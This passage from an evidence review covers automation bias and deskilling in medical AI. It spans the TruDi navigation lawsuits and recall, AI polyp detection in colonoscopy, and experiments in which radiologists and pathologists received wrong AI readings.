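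The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026) dates Donna Fernihough's operation to 19 May 2023. She alleges in her lawsuit that a carotid artery "blew" during the operation, spraying blood onto an Acclarent representative who was watching, and that she had a stroke the same day. She also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, that Dean had warned the company about unresolved problems, and that the company set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' allegations or establish whether Dean gave the warning, partly because a court order keeps the supporting material confidential.

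Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. Dean became a paid consultant to Acclarent in 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

The only appeal-court ruling in the public record of these disputes concerns when Ralph could question Acclarent. Before suing, she asked a Texas court to order the company to give a deposition (sworn testimony) and hand over documents. In her request, she raised three possible explanations for the injury: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, and a defect in the device, particularly in its AI. The trial court granted her request. Texas law gives no right to appeal such an order, so Acclarent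 asked the appeal court for mandamus, an order telling the trial court to reverse its decision.

The appeal court ruled for Acclarent in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), holding that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden. Her lawyer already had an affidavit from Dean and testimony from the monitoring company, and Acclarent had offered to identify the supplier of the AI and say whether the FDA had approved its inclusion. The court did not decide whether TruDi was defective or what caused the stroke. Yeary (2024), on the Drug and Device Law blog, welcomed the decision and argued that plaintiffs should have to file a lawsuit before they can demand information from a company.

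Ralph then sued. Both cases were still in progress when Reuters published its investigation, and no court appears to have ruled since then on what caused either injury. The FDA does not seem to have announced any action over TruDi's AI.

### The curette recall

A recall that began in September 2023 provides firmer evidence of a TruDi display error. It concerned a curette, an instrument for scraping tissue or bone, used with one version of the software. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that the tip's position on the screen differed from its real position. The possible consequences included a leak of fluid from around the brain, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull.

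Acclarent told customers to stop using the affected curettes with the system until they installed a newer version of the software. The recall covered 141 units distributed across 29 states and Washington, DC. The FDA's record lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and Biosense Webster as the original applicant for clearance. It still shows the recall as open and does not include the size of the error.

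That record does not mention AI, machine learning or either of the two patients. A software design change could be as simple as a wrong measurement for one instrument. In the Texas hearing, Ralph's lawyer referred to a voluntary recall with little explanation, but Walker's opinion does not identify which recall the lawyer meant. The recall is therefore evidence that a software change can make TruDi show the wrong position, but not of what happened in the two operations.

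### Wrong display, faulty AI or too much trust

There are three separate claims about these cases: that the display was wrong, that AI made it wrong, and that the surgeon trusted the display too much. A slipped reference can make the display wrong without any involvement from AI, and a surgeon can reasonably follow a wrong display if nothing else in view contradicts it.

The claim that the display was wrong has the most support, though little of it concerns the two strokes. Many of the injury reports allege such an error, and the curette recall confirms that TruDi has had one with another instrument. In Ralph's case, her lawyer told the court that Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". That could be because the screen showed the balloon in a safer place, but also because the surgeon misread a correct screen or because the balloon damaged the artery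 by pushing on nearby bone. If TruDi saved the instrument's positions during the operation, experts could compare them with the endoscope video and with later scans showing where the artery was damaged.

The evidence that AI caused an error is weaker. It consists mainly of the rise in reports after 2021 and allegations whose supporting documents are confidential. Most of the injury reports also allege a problem that does not clearly fit Acclarent's description of the AI. The company said the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. An error in that calculation could draw a path through an artery, but it would not obviously change where the instrument appears on the screen.

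The AI could still have affected the displayed position if Acclarent's description was incomplete. The update that added the AI could also have affected it by changing the tracking code, in which case the plaintiffs would be right that the product became less safe in 2021 but wrong about the cause. The alleged 80% target doesn't show whether either happened, because it could refer to labelling anatomy, finding a path or something else, and it can't be converted into millimetres. A better test would be to run the recorded data from each operation through the software with and without the machine learning, and see whether the displayed position or the suggested path changes.

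There is almost no public evidence on the third claim. Showing automation bias would require proof that Dean followed the display despite having evidence that contradicted it, such as an unexpected landmark seen through the endoscope or a wrong position on the screen when he touched a known point. Neither the court opinion nor Reuters' account describes what he saw or which checks he made.

If he warned Acclarent, as alleged, then he knew of problems with the new technology before the company released it. But he would not have known from a general concern about the product that the display was wrong at a particular moment, or that the company had failed to fix the problem. A court could hold either the surgeon or the manufacturer liable without deciding whether the surgeon had trusted the screen too much.

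## Polyp detection during colonoscopy

The injury reports about TruDi are hard to interpret partly because nobody has published how many operations surgeons did with it. The data on AI-guided colonoscopy are much better. Endoscopists used AI guidance in tens of thousands of live procedures in one American study alone, and pathologists can check the tissue they remove. Researchers can therefore measure both what the software adds and how endoscopists perform once they are used to it.

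### Boxes on the video

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. She looks for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it.

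Detection software analyses the video as it plays and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Some systems also make a sound, and some label the polyp as adenoma or non-adenoma.

A false alarm is a box around something harmless, such as a fold of normal tissue or a bubble. Researchers grade a false alarm as mild if the box stays on the screen for under one second, moderate if it stays for one to three seconds, and severe if it stays longer. The endoscopist can check a box immediately by looking at what is inside it. If she wrongly accepts the alarm, she makes a commission error and removes harmless tissue.

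When the software draws no box, the endoscopist has no particular spot to check. The bowel may have no polyps, the software may have failed to recognise one, or a polyp may be behind a fold where the camera never pointed. To find out, she has to search the whole lining herself. If she searches less carefully because no box has appeared and misses a visible polyp, she makes an omission error.

The software also tends to have trouble detecting the same polyps that people do. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) timed a commercial system and 21 viewers on the same clips. Four of the five polyps that the software took longest to box were also among the five that viewers took longest to find unaided.

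### A second opinion on each polyp

After finding a polyp, an endoscopist has to judge what it is. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) tested how AI opinions affect that judgement. Ten expert and 11 less experienced endoscopists watched 504 videos from real colonoscopies, each showing one polyp. In the first session, the software drew a box around the polyp without giving a diagnosis. At least two weeks later, the endoscopists watched the same videos with the AI's diagnosis added. The researchers compared every answer with the laboratory result.

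The errors were the AI's own, not planted by the researchers. Its label could change from moment to moment or disappear while it made no prediction, so viewers could see when its output was unstable.

Endoscopists were right in 76.8% of judgements when working alone and 80.2% when using the AI. According to the paper's summary, endoscopists using the AI outperformed both unaided endoscopists and the AI alone, but whether they outperformed the AI depends on how one counts the cases where it gave no clear answer. Based on an automatic reading of its output, the AI scored 79.3% if those cases count as errors and 84.5% if they are excluded.

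Reverberi and colleagues found that endoscopists gave the AI's advice more weight when it was right than when it was wrong. Correct advice multiplied their odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 3.48, and wrong advice divided those odds by 1.85. An endoscopist who would be right about a given polyp half the time alone would be right 78% of the time with correct advice and 35% of the time with wrong advice.

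The researchers give a roughly Bayesian explanation of how endoscopists could do this without knowing the correct diagnosis. In their account, each endoscopist treated the AI's diagnosis as one more piece of evidence and weighed it by how reliable it seemed in that case. The table shows how often endoscopists switched to the AI's view in the 1,524 cases where it differed from their first opinion.

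| Confidence | Switched, by endoscopist's own confidence | Switched, by AI's apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 70.3% | 27.8% |
| Low | 73.8% | 43.8% |
| High | 66.8% | 82.7% |
| Very high | 59.8% | 88.8% |

A simple calculation shows why this was sensible. Let h be the chance that the endoscopist is right and a the chance that the AI is right. If their errors are independent and they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that the AI is the one who is right is:

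a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

Endoscopists alone were right about 77% of the time. When the AI seemed very confident, it was right 91% of the time, and the formula gives it a 75% chance of being right when it disagreed with the endoscopist. When it seemed to have very low confidence, it was right 67% of the time, and its chance of being right in a disagreement falls to 38%. Endoscopists who disagreed with the AI were therefore better off switching to its answer in the first case and keeping their own in the second, which is broadly what they did.

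Endoscopists paid much less attention to their own confidence than to the AI's. Even when they had been very confident, they switched to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements, although at that level of confidence they were about as accurate as the AI. Their ratings of the AI's confidence may be biased, because they made them in the same session in which they decided whether to follow its advice. Someone who had rejected the advice might then have remembered the AI's confidence as lower than it had seemed at the time.

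The fixed order of the sessions also complicates the results. If a second look alone had multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.4, endoscopists could have given right and wrong advice equal weight and still produced the figures of 3.48 and 1.85. A practice effect that large seems unlikely, since nobody told them which answers were correct, but a group that looked twice without the AI would have shown how large it was.

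Wrong advice reduced experts' odds of being right by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the less experienced group. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts were being prudent, because they were more willing to accept a wrong "adenoma" label, and removing a harmless polyp is usually a smaller mistake than leaving an adenoma.

These endoscopists distinguished good advice from bad better than the surgeons in the gallbladder experiment, who accepted most of the wrong cutting lines. Visible signs of uncertainty in the AI's output may partly explain this, since a mock line on a still image gives no such clue. At least one author worked for Cosmo, which developed the software, though the researchers registered their predictions in advance and published their data.

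### Where endoscopists look

In Reverberi's experiment, a box already marked the polyp, so the endoscopists did not have to find it. It is harder to determine whether endoscopists search less carefully when they expect the software to find polyps.

Troya and colleagues gave viewers eye-tracking glasses and showed them 29 short clips twice, three weeks apart, once with software that drew boxes around suspected polyps and once without it. Seventeen clips contained a polyp, and the other 12 contained only the software's false alarms. The software boxed polyps after a median of 1.16 seconds. Viewers took 2.97 seconds to spot them without the software and 2.90 seconds with it, so its speed hardly helped. They found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way.

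The software's boxes led viewers to misread normal tissue more often. Viewers mistook it for a polyp in a median of four clips without the software and six with it (p = 0.001). This is a clear commission effect, but the rate in practice is probably lower, because the researchers had chosen 12 clips that contained false alarms.

Viewers' eyes also travelled less when the boxes were on. The median distance fell from 249 to 233 cm over all clips, and from 369 to 330 cm in the clips without polyps, a drop of about 11%. Troya and colleagues suspect that people were waiting for a box to appear. Viewers didn't miss more polyps as a result, but they found almost all of them with or without the boxes, so the test could hardly have detected a loss. They also didn't steer the camera, so they weren't responsible for finding polyps outside the picture.

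There is better evidence that where endoscopists look affects how many adenomas they find. In a randomized trial reported in GI & Hepatology News' *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, an eye tracker guided endoscopists to look at the edges of the screen. They found adenomas in 53.3% of patients, compared with 39.2% without the guidance, in about the same time. A detection box that holds their gaze in one place could plausibly make them miss more. This would be a form of the inattentional blindness seen with surgical overlays. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection* registers a study that tracked endoscopists' eyes in 52 live procedures. The study is complete, but no results appear to be available.

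Endoscopists may also tire of the software's alerts. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* analysed 1,700 procedures in Montreal by their place in the endoscopist's day. With the software, the adenoma detection rate was 49.9% in the first three procedures and 39.9% in later ones, about the same as without the software. The rate without it stayed at about 40% all day, which makes ordinary tiredness a poor explanation for the drop, although the order of patients was not random.

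### What the software adds overall

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which the software raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Results in ordinary practice have been less consistent. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues surveyed and interviewed endoscopists after their own trial found no benefit. Their paper, *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* (2024), notes that several other trials in routine care also failed to repeat the early gains.

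The largest test so far had more favourable results. The US Veterans Health Administration randomly chose which hospitals would receive the software, and researchers analysed more than 334,000 colonoscopies from before and after it arrived. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 hospitals that got the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that didn't, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points. Endoscopists improved whether their earlier rates were low or high. Still, a quarter of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey worried about relying on the software too much, and half thought it gave too many false alarms.

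Elsewhere, experts have gained little from the software. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German randomized trial, found no increase in detection among very experienced endoscopists. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* found no significant rise in the share of patients in whom an adenoma was detected. Endoscopists found more adenomas in total, but the extra ones were mostly tiny. GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports that the software also made no significant difference at expert centres in a trial of patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer.

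Few of the extra tiny adenomas would ever become cancer, so finding them matters less than the average gain suggests. The software also leads endoscopists to remove about 11% to 39% more harmless polyps, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, although the veterans' study found no increase in the removal of harmless tissue. No randomized trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths, according to the same review.

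An observational study reported by the HMP Global Learning Network found fewer cancers in the three years after a colonoscopy in the AI era (0.11% of patients) than before it (0.21%). The result is encouraging, but it can't show that the software was responsible, because other things may have improved between the two eras.

### The Polish study

All these trials studied colonoscopy with the software on, but Budzyń and colleagues studied how endoscopists who use it perform when it is off. They were concerned about deskilling, the loss of unaided skill after a period of working with assistance. Deskilling differs from automation bias, since there are no boxes to follow when the software is off, but a habit of waiting for boxes could cause both.

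Four Polish centres introduced AI polyp-detection software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. Nineteen endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, therefore kept doing some procedures without it. The researchers compared these unassisted procedures with procedures from the three months before the software was introduced, excluding the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction.

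| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a large drop over a few months for endoscopists with an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Serious findings did not show a similar fall. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, and endoscopists found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight after, though these numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

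The main weakness is that every centre got the software, so there was no comparison group without it over the same winter. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists other possible explanations, including time trends, seasonal variation and changes in the patients. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, and were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 barely changed the result. But the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for the reason.

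The patients may have changed in a more important way. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas than others of their age and sex, detection would have fallen with no change in skill. Endoscopists may also have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. But total workload probably rose by much less than this increase, because the count leaves out the screening procedures that stopped.

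The bottom row of the table is a reason to take the change in patients seriously. Even with the software on, endoscopists found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced. Either their own searching had deteriorated so much that the software's boxes couldn't make up for it, or there were fewer adenomas to find.

The veterans' study allows a rough check, because its comparison hospitals did not have the software and their endoscopists had little chance to become dependent on it. Relative to those hospitals, the software raised detection by about 10%. If it did the same in Poland, endoscopists who had never used it would have found adenomas in about 23% of the later patients:

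25.3% / 1.10 = 23.0%

The Polish endoscopists found adenomas in 22.4% of colonoscopies with the software off. On this estimate, deskilling accounts for only about half a point of the six-point fall. The estimate is uncertain because American veterans are mostly men with many more adenomas, and chance alone could have moved the 25.3% figure by about three points either way. Still, the Polish figures are compatible with very little deskilling.

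The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and it dropped most at the two centres with the highest starting rates. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why detection fell more in some groups than in others, but it doesn't readily explain why the overall average fell.

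In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest calling the change "skill reallocation", because endoscopists who trust the software to spot polyps may focus instead on exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless if hospitals preserve unaided skill, for instance through regular practice without AI. However, endoscopists who exposed more of the wall should have found more adenomas, and those in the study found fewer. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori reasonably describe their study as "hypothesis-generating".

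### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In June 2026, a Norwegian trial found no deskilling (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

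| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian group is the relevant comparison with Poland. After the software was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 in Poland (0.53 to 0.89). A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely in the Norwegian group, but the intervals overlap, so a smaller loss would fit both studies.

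For the less experienced group, the apparent improvement after the AI was removed disappeared after adjustment for differences between endoscopists. The three endoscopists with the lowest starting detection rates did only 56 of the group's 476 procedures in that phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The group also gained more than a year of ordinary practice during the trial, which could have hidden some deskilling.

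Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the effect may be a temporary lapse in attention that fades once endoscopists stop using the software. The results may also differ because the Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 mm. The extra polyps found with the software are mostly tiny, so endoscopists could have become worse at spotting small adenomas and the trial would not have detected it.

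A Japanese study fits the first explanation poorly, because its endoscopists also worked both with and without the software over the same period, yet their unaided detection did not decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, compared 4,712 matched procedures over three years at a hospital with the software in half its rooms. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates kept improving without the software, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Three years of practice might have offset some loss of skill, but there was no sign of a sudden drop like the one in Poland.

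*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without the software. The cancer rate was more than twice as high (p = 0.001). The letter suggests that boxes around trivial polyps distract endoscopists from dangerous ones. But the study did not randomize patients, so higher-risk patients may have ended up in the rooms without the software. It is hard to believe that boxes made experienced endoscopists overlook half of all cancers, and the much larger veterans' study found no significant difference in cancer detection.

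Even if deskilling caused the whole Polish fall, the software could still be a net benefit. Suppose it raises detection by 4.9 points when it is on, as in the veterans' study, and past use of it lowers detection by 6.0 points when it is off. A hospital would then break even if the software was off in 4.9 / (4.9 + 6.0), or 45%, of its procedures. Most hospitals that buy the software will presumably have it off far less often than that. The loss would fall on patients whose endoscopist had to work without it, perhaps because the system had failed or she had moved to a hospital without one.

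## Radiologists and pathologists given wrong readings

The large studies of live colonoscopy compared patients examined with the software to different patients examined without it. In studies of image reading, researchers can show the same mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) to 50 people, twice each, and the researchers know the right answer from a biopsy or later follow-up. Reading mammograms is also closer to real work than judging a still frame from an operation, because radiologists make decisions by looking at mammograms, although in a clinic they would often have the patient's history and earlier images too.

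### Cancers that older software left unmarked

Programs that mark suspicious spots on mammograms are much older than today's AI. The FDA approved one, ImageChecker, in 1998. It put about two marks on each case, and most were false alarms. In a British trial, 50 readers (mostly radiologists and trained radiographers) judged 180 cases with and without it. On average, the program made no significant difference to how many cancers they caught.

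In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how readers respond when the software misses a cancer. Such misses had been too rare in the trial to show this. The researchers gave 20 of the trial's readers 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked only the wrong place in 11 of the cancer cases and nothing in nine. The readers did so badly that the researchers then asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software. The table shows how often each group recalled the patient for more tests.

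| | Recalled with software | Recalled without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with marks | 8% | 13% |
| Normal cases without marks | 6% | 12% |

The gap is largest for the unmarked cancers, as expected if readers took the absence of marks as a sign that the patient was healthy. But the readers without the software recalled more patients in every row, even those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. The researchers had not assigned readers to the groups at random, so those without the software may have been better or more cautious. If that explains the nine-point gap in the top row, about 16 of the 25 points for unmarked cancers are still unexplained.

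The researchers also judged that six of the 30 cancers probably could not be seen on the films, based on the answers of six experienced readers who looked at them again knowing where each one was. Among the remaining cancers, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked ones with the software and 54% without it.

Readers may have searched unmarked films less carefully, or they may have noticed something odd and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. Their experience in the earlier British trial gave them some reason to dismiss such findings. A third of all cases in that trial were cancers, but only between 8% and 25% of the unmarked ones were. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody had told the readers about the change, and some didn't notice it. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, five thought the marks had been more useful than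 before because fewer were distracting.

In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the original trial and argued that its average hid two opposite effects. With the software, the 44 weaker readers' detection rate for the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the six best readers' rate for the 15 hardest cancers fell by 14.5 points. The software had correctly marked only four of those 15.

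The second result is less secure than it looks. Without the software, the six best readers caught 40% of the hard cancers, compared with 29% for the others. With it, their rate fell 14.5 points to about 26%, roughly level with everyone else. A similar fall would occur if some of the six had just been lucky in the unaided session, which the researchers used to identify the best readers. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely, because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to how many cancers they caught. However, they chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the results, and the finding about the best readers rests on about 90 decisions.

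### Wrong categories from a pretend AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when advice seems to come from modern AI. The 27 radiologists had to assign each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next, such as routine screening, an early repeat scan or a biopsy. They saw ten correct suggestions, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong.

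The table gives the percentage of mammograms each group put in the correct category. Details of the groups come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Readers | Average mammography experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
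| 5 very experienced | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, and the two can't be separated because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. If these readers would have been right half the time on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 points and right ones raised it by about 30. If they would have been right 75% of the time, wrong suggestions lowered it by 55 points and right ones raised it by only five. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest, which would explain part of the gap.

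The figures don't show exactly how often readers followed the AI's wrong suggestion, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader could reject the AI's category and still choose another wrong one.

Inexperienced readers had some reason to defer to the AI. They gave its accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two. If the published averages refer to the 40 test mammograms, these readers put about 62% in the correct category and would have got 70% right by copying every AI suggestion. They were also more likely than the more experienced readers to follow a suggested category that was too high. Such errors are generally safer because they tend to lead to unnecessary tests rather than a missed cancer.

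### The same readers with and without AI

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI program from Lunit. The researchers chose cases on which the program had made real errors, including 14 cancers it missed and 14 normal cases in which it marked something harmless.

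Working alone, the median reader recalled 71% of the 14 cancers the AI missed, or about ten. With the AI, the median reader recalled 39%, or five to six. Alberdi and colleagues saw a similar fall more than 20 years earlier with far cruder software.

Surprisingly, false alarms seemed to help readers, who correctly chose not to investigate 21% of the wrongly marked normal cases without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal case that six of the ten readers wanted to investigate when working alone. Only two wanted to after the AI marked three spots and gave them suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured readers about something that had already worried them.

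Readers may also have become less inclined to recall anyone in the second session, which would lower detection of the missed cancers and improve results on the normal cases. Everyone read without the AI first, so the experiment can't separate such a change from the effect of the AI. Still, recalls fell by 32 points for the missed cancers and 18 points for the false alarms, so a general drop of 18 points would leave 14 points unexplained.

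The researchers also tracked readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.47 times a second when alone and 0.44 times with the AI. This 6% drop seems too small to explain why they recalled barely half as many of these cancers with the AI. They may have seen the abnormalities and dismissed them, but an average over the whole case can't show whether they looked in the right place.

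The researchers advise companies to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can often dismiss a false mark, but to do so without adding marks. Readers spent 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more. The two aims conflict for any given model, because lowering the threshold for marking catches more cancers but also adds marks. A company would need a better model to achieve both.

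### Heatmaps and one-category errors

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, led an experiment on whether radiologists benefit from heatmaps, which are colours laid over an image to show which parts influenced the AI. His team published it in *European Radiology* in 2026, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports the details. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations without AI, then with AI recommendations, then with recommendations and heatmaps. The sessions were at least a month apart. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, an error small enough to be plausible.

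For half the shifted recommendations, the radiologists saw the AI's category before deciding. They followed the wrong category in 65 of 180 readings (36%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (18%) with them. For the other half, they judged the case before seeing the AI's category, then changed a correct judgement to match the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (34%) without heatmaps and 31 of 180 (17%) with them.

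The second pair of figures is better evidence of automation bias. Radiologists often disagree by one category, so some of those who chose the AI's wrong category after seeing it would have chosen it anyway. Someone who abandons a correct answer as soon as the AI contradicts it almost certainly does so because of the AI.

Heatmaps apparently halved both problems, but the order of the sessions makes this uncertain. By the time the radiologists saw heatmaps, they had read every case twice and had already worked through one session with an AI that was often wrong, which could have made them more sceptical even without the heatmaps. The benefit is also smaller in the team's statistical model than in the raw counts. In the model, the odds of following wrong advice with heatmaps were 0.56 times the odds without them, which would mean a fall from 36% to about 24%.

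The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heatmaps more useful. If they changed the category but kept the original heatmap, a radiologist might have seen a bright patch over a lump beside a reassuring category and become suspicious. When a model makes a real error, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may match the wrong category.

Heatmaps looked less helpful in other experiments. The pretend AI in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also displayed a heatmap, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, yet radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI suggested the wrong category. In a chest X-ray study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, doctors given wrong advice were right 23.6% of the time when the explanation pointed to a part of the image and 26.1% when it was more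 general.

### Tumour percentages

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experiment mentioned earlier for its 7% rate of harmful switches, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others, none of which the researchers had planted.

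An estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In 560 estimates made with the AI, experts switched to its side of that threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. A few of the switches in both directions would presumably have happened anyway, because people don't give identical estimates two weeks apart. The AI's advice did reduce the average error, from about 14 percentage points to 12.

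Experts rarely just copied the AI's number. The researchers measured reliance by how far each expert moved towards it:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

A reliance score of 0 means the expert kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. Suppose she first estimates 20%, the AI gives 40%, and she settles on 30%. Her reliance is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5, close to the experiment's average of 0.51. If the true figure is 20%, she has made a harmful switch, because 30% is on the wrong side of the cutoff. Averaging an estimate with an adviser's is often sensible, so a harmful switch can happen without blind trust.

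The experts gave good advice more weight than bad advice, much as the endoscopists did when classifying polyps. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. It is not surprising that they gave bad advice some weight, since they couldn't be certain it was bad.

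### Time pressure and experience

The pathology experts made half their estimates under a ten-second countdown. Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 estimates each. After a harmful switch, the final estimate missed the truth by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

With only 19 switches in each condition and a wide spread of errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that people rely on the AI more when they are in a hurry, as average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). A timer on each image is also an odd way to simulate a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

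More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, from under five years to over 15. But a pathologist who relies on the AI less will also ignore some good advice, so this doesn't show that experience made them better at judging when to follow it.

In mammography, experience seems to give partial protection. In the Milan experiment, the two least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 25 of 60 readings and the two most experienced in 18 of 60, but four people are too few to support much of a conclusion. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions hurt the performance of very experienced readers less, but this may be because they knew the right category more often to begin with, not because they were better at resisting the AI. The British screening readers, most of whom had many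 years of practice, still missed far more cancers when the AI had missed them first.

### Why 7% and 34% may describe similar behaviour

The pathology result looks milder than the mammography results mainly because the studies used different denominators. The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where a harmful switch was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The Milan figure of 34% is a share of only the readings in which the AI was wrong. The table makes the results as comparable as possible.

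| Experiment | Published result | Measured on | As a share of all readings with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour percentages | 7% harmful switches | all 560 estimates | 7% |
| Milan, AI shown second, no heatmaps | 34% harmful switches | 180 readings with shifted advice | about 10% |
| British screening readers | recalls down 32 points | 14 cancers the AI missed | about 7.5% |
| Pretend AI | gap of 37 to 60 points | wrong against correct suggestions | unknown without an unaided reading |

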